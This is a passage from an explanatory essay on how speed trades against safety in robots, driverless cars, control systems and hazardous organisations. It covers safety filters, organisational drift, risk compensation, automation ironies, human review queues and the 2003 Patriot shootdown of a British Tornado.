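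Another way to recover speed is to distinguish people from machines. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a shorter distance when the approaching object is a driverless cart, which a thermal camera can recognise by its lack of body heat. But clothes and helmets hide some of a person's heat. Mistaking a person for a cart could injure someone, while the opposite mistake only wastes time, so the software should treat doubtful cases as people.

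### Deciding fast or deciding accurately

Reaction time includes the time software needs to interpret sensor data. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that engineers must allow for the longest time the software might take. If a robot moves at 2 m/s and a person walks toward it at 1.6 m/s, each extra 0.1 s of computing adds 0.36 m to the required separation distance. A program that is 0.1 s slower but locates people more precisely would have to reduce the position error by more than 0.36 m before the robot could work closer to them.

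Driverless cars face the same problem. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and each frame has a one in ten chance of missing a pedestrian. If the misses were independent, four frames in a row would all miss the pedestrian only once in 10,000 times. To rely on that lower rate, the car must allow another 0.3 s of reaction time. With 40 m of view, this reduces its highest safe speed from 19.1 m/s to 17.6 m/s. But misses aren't independent. A van that hides the pedestrian in one frame probably hides them in the next, so waiting for more frames reduces the risk of a miss by less than calculated here.

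Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, describe another source of delay. A driverless car combines several cameras with radar, GPS and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. One camera may detect a pedestrian before another does, and the car's computers need time to reconcile their images. Cooper and Levy borrow an analogy from computer science, in which several photographers try to assemble one picture of a sky full of moving birds. If they rush, some birds may appear twice.

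Cooper and Levy conclude that no such system can be both as fast as possible and as accurate as possible. Like Hollnagel's statement about efficiency and thoroughness, their conclusion is about maximizing both at once, so faster computers can still improve both. But waiting for certainty is dangerous in a moving car, so engineers have to decide how much accuracy is enough.

Cooper and Levy argue that this decision affects the public and that policymakers should have tools to assess how a manufacturer has settled the trade-off. When they wrote, the US road safety regulator relied on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and had to collect and analyse the evidence itself when it considered a recall. With the proposed tools, regulators could set standards before cars go on sale, and investigators could tell after a crash whether the car had acted on incomplete information or had a software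 fault.

To compare manufacturers fairly, a regulator would need error rates at several reaction times, measured on the same test scenes. A single reaction time of 0.3 s means little unless the regulator also knows how often the car is wrong after 0.3 s and how much the error rate would fall after 0.5 s. The car may also wait longer in some situations than in others, which a single figure wouldn't show.

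### Bode's integral

A control system repeatedly measures how far a machine has strayed from its target and corrects the error. For example, a robot arm holding a tool in place pushes back when something nudges it. Engineers describe such disturbances by their frequency, which is low for a slowly shifting load and high for a vibration. The size of the sensitivity, |S(ω)|, is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. When |S| is 0.1, the controller removes 90% of the disturbance, and when |S| is 2, the controller doubles the disturbance.

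Bode's sensitivity integral limits how good these factors can be. For a linear control loop that would be stable without feedback, and whose response fades quickly enough at high frequencies,

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken from ω = 0 to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where the controller suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues compare this to a waterbed, which rises in one place when someone pushes it down in another (*Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, 2019).

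Suppose a controller suppresses disturbances tenfold across a band of frequencies one unit wide. If it can spread the amplification evenly over a band ten units wide, disturbances there grow by only 26%. If delays and weak motors limit it to a band two units wide, they grow by a factor of 3.2. With a peak that high, a modest change in the machine, such as a heavier load, could also make it unstable. The problem is harder for machines that would fall over without control, such as a two-wheeled balancing robot, because for them the integral is greater than zero and rises with the speed at which the machine would fall.

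An engineer who demands a quicker and tighter response from the same motors and sensors may therefore get a machine that shakes or loses control under other disturbances. Better tuning can't remove this limit. But the theorem describes a tradeoff between frequencies and doesn't include throughput or accident rates. Engineers can put the amplification at frequencies where disturbances are rare, or buy better motors. They can also measure some disturbances before they arrive and counteract them in advance, which the integral for feedback doesn't rule out.

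The theorem also doesn't apply to a company or a whole transport network, because neither is a linear control loop. Nakahira and colleagues suggest that waterbed-like effects may occur more generally, when a design that suits one environment becomes fragile in another. That is plausible, but it's an analogy, and the theorem isn't evidence for it.

### A fast layer and a slow one

Combining different kinds of control can avoid part of the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Nakahira and colleagues study a mountain biker who has to follow a winding trail while absorbing bumps. The rider goes off course if nerve signals arrive late or carry too little detail. Let T be the delay in time steps, after subtracting any advance warning, and R the number of bits of information that the signal carries per step. In the worst case, the error is at least

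max(0, T) + 1/(2ᴿ − 1)

times the size of the disturbance. Each extra step of delay adds one to the error, while each extra bit at least halves the second term. If the rider has enough warning, the first term disappears.

A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few thick fibres, which are fast, or many thin ones, which are slower but carry more information. A rider does best with some of each, because bumps come without warning and need a quick, crude reflex, while bends are visible ahead and leave time for slower, more detailed planning.

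A simple example based on the two-layer formula shows the gain. Suppose that each step of delay allows one more bit, that bumps and bends are equally large, and that the rider sees bends 10 steps ahead.

| Reflex delay (steps) | Planning delay (steps) | Smallest possible worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.01 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 |

The combination of a fast reflex and slow planning beats any whole-number delay that the two layers could share.

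Nakahira and colleagues tested the model on four people, who used a steering wheel to follow a trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel to simulate bumps. The errors with bumps and bends together didn't differ significantly from the sum of the errors with each alone, which fits a model with two separate layers. With only four participants, the test could easily have missed a difference. Nakahira and colleagues also caution that the errors may not simply add up on a real trail, where bumps shake the rider's view as well.

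Human eyes are a more familiar example. If you hold your head still and move your hand from side to side, your hand starts to blur at one or two cycles a second. If you hold your hand still and shake your head instead, the blur starts only above about 20 cycles a second. A reflex that takes about 10 milliseconds compensates for head movements, while tracking an object by sight takes about 100 milliseconds but is more accurate.

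Many machines have the same arrangement, with a slow path planner above a fast controller. *Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) also cites virtual memory in computers, which combines different kinds of hardware to similar effect. Layers move the frontier outward but don't eliminate it. In the table, almost all of the remaining error of 2.00 comes from the reflex, which still has to react to bumps after they happen. A driverless car with an excellent planner and a separate emergency brake still needs room to stop when a child rides out from between parked cars.

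### Safety filters and the freezing robot

A safety filter changes only the commands that would take a machine too close to a forbidden state. *Safe-SDL* includes such a filter to correct unsafe robot commands. Scalera and colleagues mention filters based on control barrier functions as a way to protect people without unnecessarily limiting a robot arm's speed.

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the machine is from the forbidden state. It is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter lets a command through if

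dh/dt ≥ −k·h,

where k is a positive number that the engineers choose. The machine can approach the boundary quickly from far away, but it has to slow down as it gets closer, and it can't cross. If a command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the closest command that obeys it.

For a cart that must stay at least 2 m from a wall, h is the distance to the wall minus 2 m, and the rule becomes v ≤ k·h. With k = 0.5 per second, a cart commanded to travel at 5 m/s can hold that speed until it is 12 m from the wall. The filter then slows it to 2.5 m/s at 7 m and 1 m/s at 4 m. A blanket limit of 1 m/s would give the same speed at 4 m, but would cut the cart's speed in the open from 5 m/s to 1 m/s.

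Stopping distance still matters. With k = 1, the cart can keep its full speed until it is 7 m from the wall, but it then has to brake at 5 m/s² instead of 2.5 m/s². If the brakes can't brake that hard, the guarantee fails. Engineers therefore have to build the machine's real braking limits and any sensor delay into the filter.

Around people, a safety filter can be so cautious that it stops the robot from doing its job. Suppose two people stand 3 m apart and a delivery robot needs one second to pass between them. Each person could walk 1.6 m in that time, so a filter that assumes the worst must treat the whole gap as occupied. In a dense crowd, every route may look unsafe, so the robot doesn't move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Better cameras don't solve it, because even when everyone's position is known exactly, where they will go next is still uncertain.

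Most people would make room for a robot, and a stopped robot that counts on this can get moving again, but it may then hit somebody who doesn't. Mobileye's safety model for driverless cars deals with this by expressing its assumptions about other road users as adjustable numbers and calculating safe distances from them. The company says a car that follows the model will never cause an accident. That claim is about who is to blame under the chosen assumptions, and someone who moves faster than those assumptions allow can still get hurt.

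An autonomous car can move more freely if its safety guarantee rests on less cautious assumptions, but the guarantee then covers fewer cases. More cautious assumptions make the car stop more often, which isn't always safe. A delivery robot that stops in a corridor mostly wastes time, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction can cause a crash.

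## Why do safety researchers expect speed to use up safety gains?

Many safety researchers expect that a machine that starts work with a generous safety margin will lose some of it over time, because the people who run an operation are usually short of time or money, and an unused margin looks to them like spare capacity. The evidence for this is mostly about people at work, so it applies to autonomous operations mainly through the people who choose a machine's settings and workload.

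### Shortcuts that make the work possible

In Hollnagel's air traffic example, about 700 transmissions an hour would take 55 minutes if each were as long as the standard clearance, not counting the time pilots need to read instructions back. Clipped wording would cut this to 35 minutes. The standard wording barely fits the traffic, so controllers have to clip their phrases to keep to the schedule.

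In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel treats giving up some thoroughness for efficiency as a normal part of work, and calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. Instructions never cover every condition, and time, staff and information run short, so people adjust what they do. Hollnagel argues that because these adjustments are approximate, the same ones that usually work occasionally fail. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, points out that civil servants can strike by working to the rules.

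The clipped clearance leaves out the control unit's name, the confirmation that radar has identified the aircraft, and the words "cleared" and "approved". A pilot expecting a routine clearance fills in the missing words without noticing, but one expecting something else may fill in the wrong words and hear "high speed" as an order when the controller meant it as permission.

Suppose clipping causes one extra misunderstanding in every 100,000 transmissions. A controller would go about 143 busy hours between these misunderstandings and save 47 hours of radio time in that period. Pilots' readbacks would catch many of the misunderstandings before they did any harm, so clipping would seem to the controller to have no downside.

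Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that this kind of experience misleads people. Someone who skips a step and sees no harm concludes that the step was unnecessary, and usually discovers the safe limit only after crossing it. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that hospitals used hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with gradual changes in how the operator worked, caused it to massively overdose a patient.

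### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen turned this observation into a model of whole organisations. In the model, work has three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload is more than people will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People discover what they can get away with through day-to-day variation in their work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules.

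Extra layers of protection can hide this movement. Suppose something goes wrong at a chemical plant 100 times a year, and the plant has three independent barriers against an explosion, each of which fails 1 time in 100.

| Barriers in use | Chance of an explosion each time something goes wrong | Average time between explosions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 years |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
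| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 year |

A manager who stops maintaining one barrier saves money immediately and makes an explosion 100 times as likely, but will probably retire before anything happens. If another department then neglects a second barrier for its own reasons, the plant can expect an explosion within about a year. Neither decision looked dangerous to the manager who made it. Rasmussen concludes that in systems with several layers of protection, the layers tend to decay when cost pressure dominates.

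Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Equipment added by a shipyard, trucks routinely overloaded by their companies, and too many passengers all affected the ferry's stability. Managers had also moved it to a harbour with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure, and the crew's docking procedure changed. People in different parts of the business had each tried to save money or time in their own work. Rasmussen writes that court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl show the same pattern, and that if one person's mistake hadn't set off the accident, another's would probably have done so later.

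These cases are good evidence that drift can cause disasters, but weaker evidence of how common drift is. Investigators write long reports about organisations that had accidents, but rarely about those that drifted and then corrected themselves. To estimate how common drift is, researchers would need to measure safety margins over many years in organisations they chose before knowing which would have accidents.

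In autonomous operation, drift happens only when somebody changes a setting, approves an exception or sends the machine somewhere new. Small changes can still add up. If technicians cut a warehouse robot's safety margin by 5% every three months because it keeps stopping for no apparent reason, nearly half the margin will be gone after three years. An automatic record of each change would make this easier to spot than a crew's changing habits, provided somebody compares the current setting with the original one instead of last quarter's.

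Rasmussen expects pressure to wear down larger safety margins too, so he doesn't recommend simply adding them. Safety campaigns can counter that pressure, but only while they continue. Although he is best known for the theory of drift, Rasmussen also describes a way to gain speed and safety together. He recommends finding the boundary, making it visible and letting people practise working near it. This may also make the work more productive, since operating close to a known limit can be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unpredictably. The robot controllers that continually recalculated their stopping distance saved time in a similar way.

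### A spacecraft on a schedule

NASA's space shuttle programme shows how time pressure can affect an organisation that knows its work is dangerous. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an agency that had to keep justifying its budget. More flights made funding easier to get, but a faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, managers were saying that safety came first, but NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed to finish the International Space Station.

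The programme also relied on waivers. The shuttle had over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, in some cases only if a backup also failed. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly even though engineers hadn't completely resolved potential problems with these components. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external fuel tank during launch, but every attempt to stop it had failed.

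Waivers alone don't prove that NASA was careless. Dulac and colleagues accept that an agency working at the edge of what is technically possible would never launch if it waited until it understood everything. The danger is that people start to treat an unexplained fault as harmless because it hasn't caused a disaster yet, even though a run of safe flights is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen.

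The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger accident. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the rockets' design temperature range. Pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a "permanent rush culture", in which organisations make up for delays by taking time from safety work. To return the submarine USS Scorpion to service sooner, the US Navy shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work. The submarine was later lost, though the shortened overhaul alone doesn't establish why. The link between rush and accident is more direct at Chernobyl, where managers postponed a safety test until late at night so that the reactor could keep supplying factories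 that were trying to meet their quotas. The late shift then ran the test without recognising that the delay had made the reactor more dangerous.

### Stretched systems

Drift can also happen when nobody breaks a rule, because an organisation can use every improvement to do more work. Hollnagel credits this idea, the "law of stretched systems", to Lawrence Hirschhorn. *Going Solid* (2005), an article about patient safety, quotes Hirschhorn as saying that "every system always operates at its capacity". Once new technology adds capacity, people stretch the system to use it.

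The radio example shows how this could happen. A controller who handles 50 arrivals an hour with clipped phrases has 25 minutes of free airtime, so a planner might schedule 60 arrivals. The clipped phrases would then take 42 minutes of each hour, but the standard ones would take almost 66. If something seemed wrong, the controller could just about return to the full wording with 50 arrivals, but with 60 could do so for only some of the aircraft. The schedule would then depend on clipped phrases that were at first only a convenience.

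Hospitals face a similar problem when a full intensive care unit delays work elsewhere. Suppose a unit has 10 beds and an average of 8 patients, and the hospital adds 2 beds. If the average rises to 10, the unit treats more people and still has 2 spare beds, as before. If it rises to 12, there are no spare beds and the next emergency patient has to wait. Hirschhorn's law describes the second outcome, but the first is also possible.

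*Systems Thinking for Safety* gives a more favourable view of using up safety gains, based on air traffic control. If heavier traffic could threaten safety, controllers have to improve safety before they can accept more traffic. On this view, the purpose of a safety gain is to increase capacity. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how much of the gain the extra traffic uses up.

Organisations do keep some capacity unused, especially when a regulator requires it or when running out would be obvious and embarrassing, so it is too strong to say that they always use it up. Hospitals install backup generators that stand idle almost all the time, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft further apart than they would need to if nobody made mistakes.

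### Spending safety on speed

Risk compensation is the same process in a single driver, and a little arithmetic shows how easily it can cancel a safety gain. Suppose that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, and that a new device cuts them by 20% at any given speed. Drivers cancel the benefit completely when they go faster by a factor s, where

0.8 × s⁴ = 1,

which gives s = 1.057.

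| Increase in speed | Fatal crashes compared with before the device |
|---|---|
| None | 20% fewer |
| 3% | 10% fewer |
| 5.7% | No change |
| 10% | 17% more |

A driver who used to drive at 100 km/h would cancel the device's benefit by driving at just under 106 km/h, which saves about three minutes on an hour's journey. The result depends heavily on the exponent. If fatal crashes rose only with the square of speed, drivers would have to go 12% faster to cancel the same benefit.

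The table shows how little extra speed would use up a safety gain, but finding out whether drivers actually speed up requires evidence of their behavior. Rasmussen cites a German comparison of taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, and a study of separate bicycle paths in Copenhagen, as cases where people's adaptation offset a safety measure. He doesn't give the size of either effect. These cases show that engineers can't assume a device will deliver the benefit they measured on a test track, but not that people usually cancel the whole benefit.

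Researchers also disagree about why people compensate. Gerald Wilde's theory of "risk homeostasis" holds that people try to keep their perceived risk constant, so they drive less carefully when driving feels less risky. Rasmussen thinks drivers respond to how the car handles, and stay close to the point where they would lose control. The two theories differ about a device that drivers know about but can't feel, such as a stronger passenger compartment. Drivers who learn about it should take more risks if Wilde is right, but drive much as before if Rasmussen is right, because the car handles the same way.

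Rasmussen also warns that a device can change what happens at the limit of control. A car that slides a little before it spins gives the driver time to ease off. If a redesigned car grips well until the moment it spins, a driver who approaches the limit as closely as before may have no time to recover. The driver could end up less safe, even though the new car can go faster before the driver loses control.

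A driverless car with better brakes won't drive faster or closer to other cars unless someone at the company raises its speed limit or shortens its following distance. This could make compensation more complete, because engineers can calculate exactly how much extra speed the brakes allow and apply it to every vehicle overnight. But it also makes compensation easier to prevent, because a regulator can more easily require a company to seek approval before changing a setting than get a million drivers to ignore how well their cars now brake.

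### When a safeguard adds danger

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further and argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed this view, now known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac and colleagues explain the two features the theory depends on. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects the others. When a system has both features, small failures can combine and spread before operators understand what is happening.

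Higher operating speed often tightens the coupling. Suppose one robot makes parts and another assembles them, with a shelf of 30 parts between them. If each handles one part a minute and the first breaks down, a technician has half an hour to repair it before the second runs out of parts. At five parts a minute, the technician has six minutes. The factory can restore the half hour with a shelf of 150 parts, but it has to pay for the extra space and stock.

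Perrow claims that added safeguards can make such systems worse, because each one adds parts that can fail or interact. Engineers installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, it broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted, and the reactor never fully recovered.

A safeguard reduces risk only if it removes more danger than it introduces. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a serious accident. A new safeguard halves that risk but has a 1 in 1,500 chance each year of causing an accident itself. The total risk rises to about 1.17 in 1,000, even though the safeguard usually works as intended. If operators also take more risks because they trust the safeguard, the total rises further.

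Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build systems of this kind if their accidents would be catastrophic. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backup parts and duplicate protections). Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary connections, or slow the spread of a failure. They can even limit the damage from accidents they didn't foresee, for example by putting lifeboats on a ship.

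This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but it only partly resolves the conflict with speed. Dulac and colleagues accept that designers often choose complex, tightly coupled systems because such systems can do more and work more efficiently. Simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but an operator may lose some efficiency.

### Fast, hazardous work with few disasters

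Research on "high-reliability organisations" seems to contradict Perrow. Researchers studied two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams, and found hazardous work done at a high tempo with few disasters. Kroll and colleagues summarise the practices that researchers associate with such organisations, which include treating small irregularities as warnings, valuing maintenance, having people check one another's work, and investigating failures to improve the system instead of to find somebody to blame.

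Dulac and colleagues question whether these organisations are as exceptional as they sound. According to one definition, an organisation is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. One that performed 100 hazardous operations a day and had a catastrophe every year would meet that standard because it avoided more than 36,000 others. The number of disasters avoided is a poor measure of safety without an accident rate. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities.

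Dulac and colleagues also argue that the organisations in these studies don't fit Perrow's description. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, carefully limit how aircraft pass from one to another, and keep enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers observed them in peacetime, when a captain could delay or cancel flights in bad weather with no major consequences. In war, the captain has to weigh the safety of crews and aircraft against the speed of operations. Dulac and colleagues couldn't find statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, so they can only suggest that combat makes carriers less safe.

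Even if these criticisms are right, the studies show that people can do hazardous work quickly without frequent disasters. But the organisations managed this partly because they could slow down when they needed to. A carrier may launch aircraft very quickly on most days because its captain can stop launches on the few days when they would be too dangerous. An operator who copies the speed without the authority to stop leaves out part of what kept the work safe.

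Kroll and colleagues also argue that permission to raise a concern changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that the concern will decide the matter. Otherwise, people have to argue their case each time, often with a deadline approaching. Engineers can build such an agreement into a machine, for example by having it stop when a sensor reading leaves a set range, but this works only if managers can't override the stop whenever they are behind schedule.

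### Safety designed in from the start

Leveson argues that much of the apparent conflict between speed and safety comes from adding safety too late. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) says that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made early, when engineers develop the concept, set requirements and choose the overall structure. After that, they can usually only add protective equipment or procedures to a design that already contains the hazard. These additions tend to cost more and work less well.

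For example, nurses can mistakenly connect a feeding tube to a line meant for medicine. A hospital can tell staff to check every connection, which takes time and sometimes fails, or it can buy tubes that don't fit the wrong line. The second option takes no extra time at the bedside. Leveson acknowledges that universal connectors, which fit any line, are cheaper, so there is still a trade-off, but she suggests that the cost of the remaining accidents may eventually exceed the saving.

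Designing out the hazard also protects against drift, because staff can't waive the shape of a connector the way they can waive a rule or a checklist. Leveson describes outpatient surgery units that faced pressure to treat more patients and more complex cases. To manage the risk, hospitals introduced staffing ratios, pauses before procedures, checklists and requirements to involve specialists, but doctors and nurses often waived these controls to save time.

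This doesn't stop people from using the safety gain for other purposes. A hospital with safer tubes might assign each nurse more patients, and a company with safer robots can still run them faster. Leveson aims to eliminate or minimize conflicts between productivity and safety, and she accepts that design always involves trade-offs. Her position is narrower and much easier to defend than the claim that the two never conflict.

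### Always, or often under pressure?

Commercial aviation is the clearest evidence that operators don't always use up their safety gains. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes how aviation decided early that safety paid, at a time when Boeing wanted to create a market for commercial air travel. Leveson writes that aviation has cut accident rates to extremely low levels while meeting its transport and business goals, with tens of millions of flights a year.

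Aviation also has unusual advantages. Crashes are public, passengers can refuse to fly, and independent investigators examine accidents. An operator whose failures are less visible has less reason to protect its safety margins. Leveson cites research on schemes that rewarded the groups of workers with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell but serious accidents rose, because people hid minor incidents that everyone could have learned from. A laboratory that earns more autonomy through incident-free runs has the same incentive to hide minor incidents.

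The evidence much better supports the claim that operators under pressure often use up safety gains by going faster. This drift is most likely when the people who gain from extra speed can also loosen the safety constraint, and when nobody notices the lost margin until there is an accident. A delivery company that can raise its robots' top speed without telling anyone meets these conditions. If it has to publish the robots' stopping distances and get an outside inspector's approval for any change, it may still want to go faster, but it can't use up the margin quietly.

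## Can people supervise machines that act faster than they do?

An inspector can approve each change to a delivery robot's top speed because a company proposes such changes only occasionally. Supervising the robot while it works is harder because the person has to keep up with it, notice when something goes wrong, and be ready to take over.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

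Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator moves a chemical process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may handle them like a novice. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire.

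Operators also need an overview of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before getting that overview.

Even watching a machine is difficult. Bainbridge cites research showing that highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

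If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so a supervisor can't check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the supervisor has little basis for overruling it.

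Most of Bainbridge's remedies take time or money. Operators can control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the machine can shut itself down. If people must follow its decisions in detail, it has to make them at a pace they can follow, even when that is less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she thinks only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant. She concludes that, ironically, the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

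### Testing the argument

Bainbridge offers more argument than measurement, but later researchers tested parts of her argument. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree is higher when a machine does more of a task or takes over its later stages, for instance choosing a patient's treatment as well as diagnosing the illness.

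More automation was generally associated with better performance while the machine worked, and with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (average rank correlations of +0.51 and −0.34). People also tended to know less about the state of the system as automation increased. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The pattern was strongest in the six experiments that compared machines that only supplied information with machines that chose actions. In those experiments, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, which not all six measured.

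These correlations show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much, because the analysis used only the ranking of conditions and whether differences were statistically significant. Most of the participants were students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the analysis included few real operators in complex workplaces.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full simulator. With more automation, the crews handled failures no worse and were more aware of the situation. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had sided with Perrow's view that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, which would make laboratory tasks a poor guide to a control room.

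Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study didn't test their claim. The automation helped crews follow written procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed. The study also didn't measure routine performance. Its awareness test covered which readings mattered but not their current values, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

The point about the valve is strong, because a working assistant should help people deal with a broken plant. But it doesn't show that experts suffer the effect when the assistant itself breaks, and Wickens and colleagues call that question open. Results for partly automated cars are also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some studies found drivers' mental workload was poorly suited to the task, while others found it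 was similar to the workload of manual driving.

### One reviewer and a queue

A fully alert and skilled supervisor can still run out of time. Suppose a machine must wait for a person to approve each action. If the reviewer can clear μ actions an hour and λ arrive, the average time from an action's arrival to the decision is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

For a reviewer who can clear 12 an hour:

| Actions arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
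|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 13 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A review takes five minutes on average, so when 11 actions arrive an hour, an action waits about 55 minutes for its review to start. The delay becomes serious well before the reviewer reaches full capacity.

The formula assumes a single reviewer who takes actions in order and never takes a break. It also assumes that actions arrive independently at random, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that the rates stay the same for a long time. If arrivals were evenly spaced and every review took exactly five minutes, no action would have to wait at 11 arrivals an hour. At 13 an hour, the backlog would grow by one action every hour even with this regularity.

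If a second reviewer shares the queue, the average time to a decision at 11 an hour falls from 60 minutes to just over 6. But each reviewer is then idle for more than half the day, and a manager under pressure to save money may want to send them more work.

Now suppose the machine produces 60 actions an hour. The operator can slow it to the reviewer's pace, hire several more reviewers, or ask for faster reviews. To keep the average time to a decision at 10 minutes, a single reviewer would have to work at a rate of 66 actions an hour, or one every 55 seconds. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful, a five-minute review catches 80% of them, and a 55-second review catches 30%. The reviewer then misses a harmful action about every 83 hours when the machine produces 6 actions an hour, and about every two and a half hours when it produces 60. Harmful actions get through 35 times as often when the machine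 works 10 times as fast.

Some systems avoid the wait by acting unless a person objects in time. Suppose the person has 10 minutes to object to each action and reviews the actions in order. Under the same assumptions, the system acts before the person has finished reviewing in 37% of cases when actions arrive at 6 an hour, and in 85% when they arrive at 11 an hour.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

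The US Army's Patriot system uses radar and computers to find incoming missiles and aircraft, and fires missiles to destroy them. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), it fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for fighting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it is easier to mistake one target for another.

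During the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado over Kuwait as it descended towards its base, killing both crew members. The battery's radar display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence and followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

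On this account, people decided to fire, but they had little evidence beyond what the computer had already used. A reviewer who has only the machine's evidence will tend to repeat its mistakes. The computer had classified the aircraft by its flight path and its failure to answer an automatic radio query, known as "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had no wider picture of the airspace.

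The inquiry counted all of these failures as contributory factors. It also criticised the crew's training, which taught them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system" but didn't focus on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria could have protected the Tornado without slowing the battery down, though they might have missed a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

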